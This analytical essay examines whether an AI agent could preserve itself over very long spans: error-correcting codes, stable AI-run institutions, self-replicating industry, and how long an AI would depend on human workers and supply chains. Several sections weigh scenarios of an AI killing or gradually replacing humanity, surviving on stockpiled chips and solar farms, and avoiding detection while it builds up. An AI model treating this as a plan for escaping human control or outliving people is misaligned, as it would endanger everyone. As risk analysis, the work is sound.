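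Over a billion years, a single uncorrected bit flips five or six times on average and has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping. With three copies, the chance that two flip on the same day is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². With five, the chance that three flip is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². A petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which gives these totals:

| Copies of each bit | Chance per day that the vote goes wrong | Expected wrong bits in a petabyte after a billion years |
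|---|---|---|
| 1 | no vote | 4 × 10¹⁵ (half of them) |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |

Five copies therefore give a 99.99% chance that every bit of the petabyte is correct after a billion years. The system would correct about 600,000 flips a day. Longer intervals between votes increase the risk of error, as they did for whole copies. With monthly votes, the chance of at least one wrong bit rises from 0.01% to about 9%, and with yearly votes the agent should expect about 13 wrong bits.

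Keeping the five copies at each of five distant sites, to guard against local disasters as well, would take 25 petabytes. An agent that stored everything this way would use 96% of its storage for redundancy.

A better code removes most of that burden. Engineers have long used BCH codes, which can correct several errors per block. One of them adds 39 check bits to a block of 4,096 data bits and corrects any three errors in it. At Finnveden's error rate and with a daily check, the chance of losing any block of the petabyte in a billion years would be below one in two million. This is safer than keeping five copies, and it takes 1% more storage instead of 400%. The comparison holds only for scattered flips, because a code confined to one chip is no help if the whole chip fails. Protecting data against random flips takes so little extra storage that it gives an agent almost no reason to limit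 the size of its archives.

### Machines in which every part is unreliable

Finnveden's estimate assumes that the system counts the votes correctly. But the circuits that compare the copies and the processors that use the data can also fail. Long calculations are especially vulnerable because each step relies on earlier results.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann showed how to control errors when every part is unreliable, including the parts that do the correcting. His machines consist of gates, components that take in a few bits and output one. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

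The basic step is to run three copies of a circuit on the same input and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which passes on the value that at least two of them share. If each circuit's output is wrong with probability η, the output of the majority gate is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the formula for voting on three copies of a bit. The other terms account for the majority gate's own mistakes, which usually make a correct result wrong but occasionally make a wrong one correct.

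Suppose gates fail 1% of the time and the circuits' outputs are wrong 10% of the time. One round of voting cuts the error to 3.7%, a second to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. If gates fail 20% of the time, the same procedure raises the error from 10% to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and eventually to 50%, when the output is no better than a coin toss. This procedure can hold the error down only if gates fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, the voting gates add errors faster than they remove them.

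A computer also has to combine different bits, and a gate that does so cannot use one input to correct another. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with voting steps. His proof that this works covers only gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time.

Later researchers found exact thresholds, which Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, reviews and extends. Hajek and Weller showed that for gates with three inputs the threshold is one in six, or 16.7%. For gates with two inputs, the most common kind, it is

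(3 − √7)/4 ≈ 8.86%

Evans and Pippenger showed that reliable computation is possible below this rate using only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Unger proved that no combination of two-input gates can compute reliably at or above it. These results concern formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Unger conjectured that the two-input threshold is the same for circuits that reuse outputs. Evans and Schulman had proved looser limits for such circuits, 14.6% for two-input gates and 21.1% for three-input gates.

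Digital hardware already has error rates far below all of these thresholds, so they are no obstacle to a capable agent. They would matter if it chose components that are smaller or use less power but make more errors. It could then correct the errors with redundancy, but only while the error rate stayed below the relevant threshold.

### Why reliable computing stays affordable

Von Neumann's first design needed far too many gates. Each layer of voting needs three separate copies of everything that feeds into it, so the number of gates roughly triples with each step added to the longest chain of operations. He calculated that a chain of 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates. The output also could not be more reliable than the last gate.

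His second design avoids both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same bit. If at least 93% of them carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7% do, it counts as a 0. Anything in between is a malfunction. A bank of N gates performs each operation, with each gate taking one wire from each incoming bundle. Further gates then shuffle and recombine the wires to reduce the share of wrong ones before it can grow. If these are majority gates, for example, a bundle with 7% of its wires wrong comes out with 1.4% wrong, plus any errors the gates add. The machine keeps the same copies from start to finish, so it does not have to triple them at each step.

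Von Neumann assumed gates that fail 0.5% of the time. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. A system the size of the human nervous system that makes a serious error once in 10,000 years would need only 28,000 wires per bundle, although it performs about two trillion times as many operations between errors. He considered such bundles impractical with the technology of his day. Modern gates fail so rarely that a few copies would be enough.

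The bundles grow slowly for the same reason as the number of spares in a machine with many essential parts. Suppose a calculation has w operations and the agent accepts a total risk δ of a wrong result. Each operation can then fail with a probability of about δ/w. If r units perform each operation and vote, the probability of failure falls exponentially with r, roughly as e^(−cr) for some constant c. The number of units needed per operation is therefore

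r ≈ ln(w/δ) / c

The whole calculation takes w × r operations, so for a fixed risk the total grows in proportion to w log w. Suppose a processor makes one mistake in a million operations and the voting is error-free. Repeating each operation three times is enough for a calculation of a billion operations, with a 0.3% risk of error. Five repetitions are enough for 10¹⁴ operations and seven for 10¹⁹, at lower risks. Each 100,000-fold increase in length requires only two more repetitions.

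Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved that circuits of unreliable gates cannot avoid this logarithmic factor for at least one simple task, finding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Gács (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, describes a different arrangement that can use less hardware because it multiplies the space required by only a constant. Either way, an agent that doubles an already huge calculation needs little more than double the hardware or running time.

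### The argument for very stable institutions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draw on these results to argue that AGI would make extremely long-lived institutions possible. Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors interpret the founding documents differently. An institution run by AI could store entire minds and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a judgement on a new case. Error correction would keep the stored minds identical bit for bit. If the institution also dispersed its copies and promptly replaced any it lost, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. The Forethought report calls this "baseline stability". The argument requires only AI of roughly human ability.

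In their report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that information can be preserved, but less certain that AI systems would keep acting on the same goals. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could choose complete stagnation. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

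This case is stronger than Hobson's unexplained 10⁻⁴⁰ because it specifies the mechanisms and some of their trade-offs. It supports his claim that an advanced agent could keep its own program and goals intact. But an institution that gives up growth to protect itself is very different from an agent that always gains from acquiring more. The argument also assumes that an industry will supply power and new machines for as long as the institution lasts.

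### What correction depends on

Error correction needs discrete states. A slightly weakened 1 is still recognisably a 1, so a circuit can restore it to full strength. If the agent stores a quantity as a continuously variable voltage, any voltage might be the right one, so small disturbances go uncorrected and accumulate with each copy. This restriction is minor in practice, since digital computers can simulate continuous processes as precisely as their users need.

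The requirement that components fail independently is harder to meet. Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate "unrealistic", because a component's failures may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also warned that in a machine with feedback loops, an error can return to the gate that made it and persist. His design shuffles the wires to prevent this, but he only conjectured that a particular way of shuffling them would work.

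As with whole copies at different sites, even a very rare shared cause would undo Finnveden's estimate. If a common fault flipped three copies of a given bit with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ per day, the agent should expect about 3,000 wrong bits after a billion years instead of almost certainly none. And if every copy runs the same faulty program, they all make the same mistake, so voting can't correct it.

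The system also needs working hardware. No code can recover data from a disk that has lost all its magnetism, and a daily vote needs electricity and somewhere to write the results. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components*, a 1968 paper from Bell Labs, shows that memories and processors made entirely of unreliable parts can work reliably, but an owner must still replace parts that fail completely.

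### Changes that come from correct processing

Error correction ensures that a machine does what its program specifies, but it does not prevent the program from changing the agent in ways the agent would not want. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, learning may alter them. Suppose three copies of a system receive the same data and calculate the same update to their settings. If that update shifts their goals, the copies will still agree, so a majority vote among them will not detect the change.

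Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies for this problem. An institution could often reset its systems to a trusted earlier version, or have less experienced versions supervise more experienced ones. It could also brief many fresh copies of a system in different ways and compare their decisions. Voting among copies with different experiences would remove random drift, but not a change that the same lesson produces in all of them.

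These remedies limit what the agent can learn. The Forethought report acknowledges that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently, and that the most cautious institutions might have to halt technological progress. That limit would hinder an agent expanding into unfamiliar places, because it would have to learn how to operate there. Even with a perfect copy of its original goals, it would still need to work out what they mean in situations its designers never considered.

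Remmelt Ellen makes a more radical claim in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a LessWrong post about "substrate-needs convergence". A self-maintaining AI must keep replacing its parts, and Ellen argues that variants whose side effects help them get maintained and copied will become more common. Correction removes only the variants it can detect, so it favours those that escape detection. A commenter replies that checksums and copies that inspect one another can make lasting corruption exponentially unlikely, which would leave almost no variation for selection to act on. Ellen answers that methods for correcting flipped bits do not extend to software viruses or interactions between factories. The commenter's argument is convincing for software that machines copy exactly, but not for variation that comes from learning or manufacturing. However, Ellen offers no model showing that selection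 on that variation would outpace a competent agent's inspections.

### Designs and machines

These guarantees do not cover turbines, mines or power lines. Majority voting among three pumps does not repair a worn bearing, and check bits do not supply the steel for a new one. An agent can use error correction to protect the bearing's design and the software that controls the pump and schedules its maintenance.

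If a factory made each bearing by copying the previous one, small errors would accumulate over thousands of generations, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy. The factory can keep the thousandth bearing as accurate as the first by working from a stored design and rejecting any bearing outside its tolerances. But it needs metal, energy, machine tools and gauges precise enough to tell a good bearing from a bad one, and the tools and gauges wear out too.

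## Maintaining the physical base without people

When a bearing, machine tool or gauge wears out, a factory has to make a new one, and people now build, run and repair nearly all factories. The calculations about spare copies assumed that replacements keep arriving. An AI system would need to take over a long chain of work to supply those replacements without human help.

### The repair chain behind one chip

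When a processor in a data centre fails, something has to detect the fault. Monitoring software can spot a dead chip within seconds, but a leaking pipe or an overheating power unit may need an inspection. Some operators use robots for these inspections. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, describes a large site in Utah where four-legged robots with thermal cameras look for failing power and cooling equipment and alert a human technician when they find a problem.

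To replace a chip, a technician opens the rack, unplugs the right cables, removes the faulty part, seats a new one without damaging its contacts and reconnects everything. When the spares run out, a chip factory has to make more. The factory needs very pure silicon wafers, special chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the wafers. These machines contain lenses, lasers, motors and chips from other factories. The whole supply chain depends on quartz mines, refineries, ships and power stations, whose pumps, bearings and control systems also fail.

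Chip factories run on chips, so the chain of dependencies is circular. An agent can do without some links for longer than others. A data centre that loses its electricity stops when its batteries and emergency fuel run out. It would lose capacity gradually without technicians, and could run for years on its existing processors without a chip factory, as long as the rest of the chain kept working.

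### Closure and the last few per cent

A system has full *closure* if it can make all of its own parts. If it can make only 90% of itself, its closure is 90%. The term comes from research on self-replicating machines, which have to build complete copies of themselves. An agent that only wants to maintain itself can make parts more slowly, because it only has to replace them as they wear out. But everything wears out eventually, so it must still be able to make every kind of part.

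John von Neumann founded this field. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe his "kinematic machine", which moves about in a sea of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself. It then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The design shows how a machine could in principle copy itself, but it depends on a supply of parts that have already been made.

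Most of the work of building a machine is making its parts. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) proposes measuring a machine's "degree of self-replication" by comparing the complexity of the whole with the complexity of the parts it starts from. A robot that copies itself by snapping together a few modules scores low if each module contains a microprocessor, because the difficult manufacturing was already done in a chip factory.

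Whether a set of machines can make all of its own parts depends on how quickly the list of requirements grows. Suppose a factory has N parts, and making each part requires on average m further parts that the factory does not yet have. Those mN additions require m²N more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total is

N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m)

At m = 0.5 the finished factory has twice as many parts as the original design, and at m = 0.99 it has a hundred times as many. If m is 1 or more, the parts list never ends and closure is impossible. Freitas and Zachary state this condition and add that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

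Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that nobody has found a fundamental obstacle to full closure. Their evidence that machines can supply all their own materials and energy is that the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. This is a good argument, but people work in those factories. For closure in information, the ability to control every process without outside help, they cite computer viruses. Viruses copy themselves on hardware that people build and maintain, so they are weak evidence that software could run a chip factory.

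The last few per cent of closure are the hardest because they consist of the rarest materials and the most intricate parts. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory on the Moon would have to process to get every chemical element it needed to build one tonne of itself:

| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | Tonnes of soil per tonne of factory |
|---|---|---|
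| Same mix as US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 |
| Factory designed for the Moon | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 tonnes of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. The rest of the digging is for scarce elements. If the factory needs a kilogram of an element present at one gram per tonne of soil, it has to process a thousand tonnes. Careful design can greatly reduce the digging. The 18-element factory needs one sixty-sixth as much soil as the one that copies US industry.

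Intricate parts are harder to make on site. Early studies of space manufacturing concluded that a factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needed and import the rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", including ball bearings, precision instruments and above all microchips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as one of its chips. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft that would build copies of itself but bring its circuitry, power cables and laser optics from Earth.

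Importing vitamin parts is sensible for a single factory but becomes a burden as the factory grows. If a 100-tonne factory on the Moon has 96% closure and doubles in size every year, it needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year and about 4,100 tonnes in the eleventh. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, conclude that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would be too expensive to launch. They propose landing about 12 tonnes of equipment over some twenty years, starting with crude machines roughly at the level of 1700s technology. Each generation would build a more advanced one until the industry could make its own lithography machines. Their model, which they describe as very rough, assumes that robots will by then build such machines as well as human workers do.

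An AI system on Earth would not have to pay for rockets, but its needs would grow in the same way. If it could make 96% of what it used and relied on people for the other 4%, doubling its holdings would double what it needed from people.

### The case that AI cannot yet do without people

Neyer bases his argument partly on his time at Google, where getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably turned out to be very hard. He thinks most people, including most who work in technology, badly underestimate how often computers break and how much repair they need. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood* applies this view to a question set by the Future Fund, a philanthropy offering prizes for essays on AI. The fund had estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and Neyer argued that the chance was 5%.

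His main reason is that an AGI that suddenly killed everyone would destroy the supply chains that kept its hardware running. Replacing people would take time and put the AGI in danger. It might not be worthwhile, since people repair and copy themselves and are made of abundant materials. He also suggests that an AGI might keep people as a hedge, because no plan can guarantee survival in a chaotic world and people are vulnerable to different things than machines are. The essay does not show how these considerations lead to 5% rather than 10% or 1%.

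Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years, according to an essay on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group. The essay describes their supply chain as among the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job. To survive, an AI that killed everyone would therefore have to make new chips using skills it had never tested.

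The AI could test those skills first, but the essay argues that people would then have a good chance of noticing. An AI running its own power grid or making its own semiconductors is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. The AI might also persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

This is a convincing argument against a sudden break with humanity for any AI that still depends on today's factories. It is less clear how long such an AI would last. A commenter on the essay complained that it omits obvious partial remedies because it isn't written from the perspective of an AI looking for solutions.

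### How long an agent could live on what exists

One remedy is to stockpile spares. One reader suggested that an AI could run for ten years on idle disk drives and extra copies. This reader thinks the main disagreement is over how long the AI would need to get its own supply chain working, and that spares could last until then.

An agent can make a stockpile of processors last much longer if it accepts running only a small fraction of them at a time. Suppose it has 100,000 processors that last six years on average and fail at a constant rate while in use. If it runs all of them, only about 1,000 will still work after 28 years. If it runs 1,000 at a time and replaces failures with spares, the supply would last nearly 600 years if idle processors didn't age. Because they do, the real figure would be much lower, but the agent could still gain decades.

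The agent could also build a simpler chip industry than the one people have. Commercial factories aim to make vast numbers of chips cheaply, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light in very complex machines. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment. The beam draws point by point, which is too slow for most commercial production, but an agent that could wait could use huge numbers of these machines or settle for older kinds of chip. It would then have fewer kinds of machine to make but many more machines to power and repair, and it would still need pure silicon, chemicals and vacuum pumps.

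Electricity is the more urgent problem. Grids have to match supply and demand from moment to moment, gas and coal plants need fuel, and crews have to repair lines after storms. Sceptics therefore expect the grid to collapse within days or weeks of losing its staff, long before the chips wear out. Those who think the AI could keep its power reply that solar panels last for decades and that hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run unattended for weeks or months. But a working generator is little use to a distant data centre if the grid between them is down, and a nuclear reactor normally shuts down when it loses its grid connection.

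Wiring solar panels directly to the computers avoids the grid. An AI processor and its cooling use roughly a kilowatt. If the panels average a fifth of their rated output, one processor needs about a dozen 400-watt panels and a battery for the night. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than 12 million panels. The grid objection is therefore weak against a small system that has prepared, though it remains strong against a large one that loses its operators overnight. An agent might survive on a few thousand processors at its own solar farm while losing nearly everything else it owned.

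### Replacing people gradually

An agent that keeps people at work until it has replacements avoids such a gap. Ngo wrote that Neyer had a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating them away. He added that automation happens by default as machines get cheaper, and that people will not be the cheapest workers forever.

Neyer doubted that robots would be more efficient than people. A person runs on about 90 watts and can unplug a fibre-optic cable and debug a neural network, whereas robots need scarcer materials and don't heal. Hobson replied that growing food is a poor use of sunlight, because photosynthesis is about a tenth as efficient as solar panels. At that ratio, the sunlight that feeds one person could run a 900-watt robot. People also take years to train, while a robot can receive its instructions at once. Hobson added that robots could take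 ten times as long as people on each task if they were reliable, since an agent with plans on a cosmic timescale could wait.

Neyer responded to Ngo by proposing a warning sign, a sealed data centre in which machines repair everything and the only outside supplies are discarded consumer electronics. The prize essay contains a more general version of the same test, which is whether any fully automated data centre can keep running without a global supply chain. In 2022 Neyer thought the industry was far from this. The sign would be easy to recognise, but it might come late or never. An agent whose factories on several continents supplied one another would not need people, even if no single building could maintain itself.

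### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a broader milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The term means a set of AI systems, chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep growing, it would also have to find new raw materials, cope with its own pollution and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

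AI self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that knew how to build and maintain power stations might not get enough robots into place in time if people were still doing that work. Cotra expects this delay to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

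Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Lee's forecast rests largely on how slowly physical technology spreads. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small robots delivered lunches along the pavement, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have the robots. He suspects that reliability and repair costs were part of the reason. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor makes no economic sense when a human body can work for decades.

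Frequent breakdowns do not by themselves prevent robots from maintaining one another, however. Suppose a robot works for T hours on average before it fails, and each repair takes h hours of robot labour, including the work of making the spare parts. The share of the robots' labour left for other tasks is then

1 − h/T

A robot that works around the clock and fails once a week has a T of 168 hours. If a repair takes 20 hours of labour in all, the robots spend 12% of their time on repairs. If it takes more than 168 hours, they cannot keep up and their numbers shrink. This is closely related to Freitas and Zachary's condition that each part must require fewer than one new part. For Lee's worn elbow, the important quantity is the total labour needed to make a new motor, from mining onward.

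Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the practical knowledge they needed. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial incentive to train AI on those workers' skills while people still run the factories. She adds that future systems may learn well enough to work out missing skills from textbooks and trial and error.

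They also disagree about how much the last bit of automation matters. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it when it breaks. This remaining work would be spread across mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world, so a small group of people in one place couldn't do it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of the work, that still leaves enough for 300,000 people. Cotra believes general-purpose robots will eventually do these scattered jobs, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at roughly the same time.

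Cotra's forecast would lengthen if general-purpose robotics stalled over the next few years. Lee would shorten his if humanoid robots became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still clumsy.

### What robots could do by late 2026

General-purpose robotics is advancing. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the system worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each car required, with a 96% success rate. DeepMind described this as a pilot and has released the model only to its robotics partners.

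A success rate of 96% is useful in a factory where someone can correct the mistakes, but a repair requires many correct actions in a row. If the robot succeeded at each step 96% of the time, it would complete only 44% of twenty-step repairs without an error. If it noticed each failure and could retry that step once, it would complete 97%, provided the failed attempts had not broken the part.

General language models can control robots too, with uneven results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could walk the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading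 a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. The models consistently struggled with grasping, and when they did get a box onto a shelf, the robot had held it by pressing it between its palms.

Not all of these failures come from poor hands. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With new control software but the same model, it went from five successes in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Similarly, in Anthropic's own tests in 2026, language models mostly failed when they had to move each joint themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a designer of robot challenges who had expected inserting a key to require a sense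 of touch. A robotics company did it with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. These results favour Cotra's view that robots' control systems hold them back more than their bodies do.

Precise work is still difficult for general models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that an earlier version of Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge but badly on tasks such as inserting tubes into a rack, where specialised robot models did better. Replacing a server part requires both general knowledge and precise movement. A plausible system would use a general model to diagnose the fault and plan the repair, and a specialised one to control the robot's fingers.

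Meta has begun testing robots on this kind of work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a mechanical finger that presses power buttons, two-armed robots that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a mobile lift that re-seats components. Some workers complain that the robots spend too long charging. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) quotes an employee's estimate that automation could replace up to 80% of some people's workload. Handling cables is much the same problem that Neyer found so hard at Google. These trials cover only work inside the data center, and people still supervise the robots, repair them and make the spare parts.

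The published results are also mostly success rates for individual tasks. They include little data on how many hours a robot works between breakdowns or how much labour its repair takes, and Lee's objection depends on those quantities.

### Which capability would end the dependence

Ngo asks what would end an AGI's risk of breakdown. The most plausible answer is a workforce of robots that can repair one another and run all the industries they depend on, including chip factories. Robots that could only replace server parts would postpone the AGI's breakdown until the spares ran out.

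Nanotechnology would make closure easier if it worked. Freitas and Merkle compare a chip-making machine, which would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, with a molecular arm of about fifty parts, which in theory could assemble its own mass in four seconds. But the arm is only a design, and an AGI would not need nanotechnology. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that ordinary robots that build more robots would be enough, with chip factories the main difficulty. Its guess that an AI could set this up in about a year is not based on a calculation. The lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues takes decades, but it starts on bare ground with a few tonnes of equipment, whereas an AI on Earth could start with existing factories.

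Dependence on people is therefore probably temporary, although it could last for decades. Human workers already do every job in the chain, and nothing known in physics prevents machines from doing them. As one commenter on Neyer's prize essay pointed out, an AGI could stop depending on people if it had molecular nanotechnology, robots that could practically maintain infrastructure, or an engineered creature much better at maintenance than a human. Any one of the three would be enough.

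An agent that no longer needed people would still need an industry of some minimum size. Below that size, growth makes the agent more secure, because every factory it lacks leaves it dependent on someone else. This is contrary to Neyer's worry about large holdings. Once the agent can make everything it needs, a second chip factory is a valuable spare, but a hundredth one adds almost nothing to its independence and still needs upkeep.

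The minimum size also increases the resources needed for dispersion. Five data centres on five continents can survive a fire or a flood at any one of them, but if they all get their chips from the same factory, they will all run down when it closes. To make them fully independent, the agent would have to build five complete industries.

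## Shared failure modes

Even five complete industries might not fail independently. They could run the same control software, use the same transformer design or lie in the path of the same solar storm. Each of these is a *shared failure mode*, a single cause that can disable many copies at once. Engineers call the result a common-cause or common-mode failure. Such causes were left out of the earlier estimate that five sites would almost certainly preserve an agent's data for a billion years.

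### One failure in a hundred

The usual way to include them comes from nuclear safety, where reactors rely on spare pumps, valves and generators. K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that strike every copy at the same time, while the rest are independent. If each of N copies fails with probability p in a given period, the chance of losing them all is

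[(1 − β)p]ᴺ + βp

Adding copies shrinks the first term exponentially but leaves the second unchanged.

In the five-site example, each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and the agent replaces lost copies within a day. If β is zero, the agent loses all five copies on the same day once every 10¹⁵ days on average, or 2.7 trillion years. Now suppose that one in a hundred of each site's failures has a cause that also destroys the other four copies. Each site fails about once every 2.7 years, so the agent loses all five copies about once every 270 years on average.

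| β | Chance per day of losing all five copies | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.7 trillion years |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 trillion years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 2.7 billion years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 million years |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 2,700 years |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 270 years |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 27 years |

The agent needs a β of about 10⁻¹² to come close to the original estimate. At that value, shared causes add as much risk as independent failures, which raises the total risk over a billion years from 0.04% to 0.07%.

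At a β of 1%, extra sites soon stop helping. One site lasts 2.7 years on average, two last about 250 years and three about 274. Going from three sites to a thousand adds almost nothing. The agent would gain more by making each site more reliable, because halving p doubles the time between total losses if β stays the same.

When engineers lack records of joint failures, they often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, scores eight features of a system, including the separation and similarity of its parts and the training of its staff. Its results range from 30% for the worst possible answers to about 0.1% for the best, which is still a billion times too high for the five sites.

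These checklists are for safety equipment, whose copies are often in the same plant and depend on the same staff. Sites on different continents have less in common, and a superintelligent agent might achieve a much lower β than any factory. But the scores are expert judgements and don't support a figure like 10⁻¹².

The beta-factor model is pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause always disables every copy. In Vesely's binomial failure rate model, from 1977, shocks arrive at random and each copy has some chance of surviving them. If that chance is 50%, a shock destroys every copy one time in 32 when there are five copies, and about one time in a million when there are twenty. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from stresses such as heat and vibration, which may disable the copies over a longer period. Quick replacement helps against these slower causes, provided that the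 new copies do not have the same weakness.

### Why separate designs fail together

An agent could try to lower β by running different software at each site. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, voting would protect against programming mistakes as well as it protects against flipped bits.

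Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Later researchers call this the input's difficulty. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

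chance of joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, the probability that two separately written programs both fail would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is, on average, that square plus the variance in failure probability across inputs, which cannot be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if all inputs are equally difficult.

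Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1% causes 10% of programs to fail. An average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, because 1% of inputs are hard and each program has a 10% chance of failing on those. The variance in failure probability across inputs accounts for 99% of these joint failures. Five programs all fail on one input in ten million, compared with one in 10¹⁵ if failures were independent.

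In this example, each additional program still makes it ten times less likely that all of them fail. But if one input in a billion makes every program fail, no number of versions can bring the rate of total failure below one in a billion.

Majority voting reaches its limit sooner, because it fails when only half of the versions are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for several assumed distributions of difficulty. In one, where an average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently. In another, no number of versions could bring the rate below five in a million. They also found a case where seven versions were best and adding more made the system worse. This can happen because, when 60% of all programs fail on an input, a single program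 still has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote among many is almost certain to be wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so the size of the effect was still unknown. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured it. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

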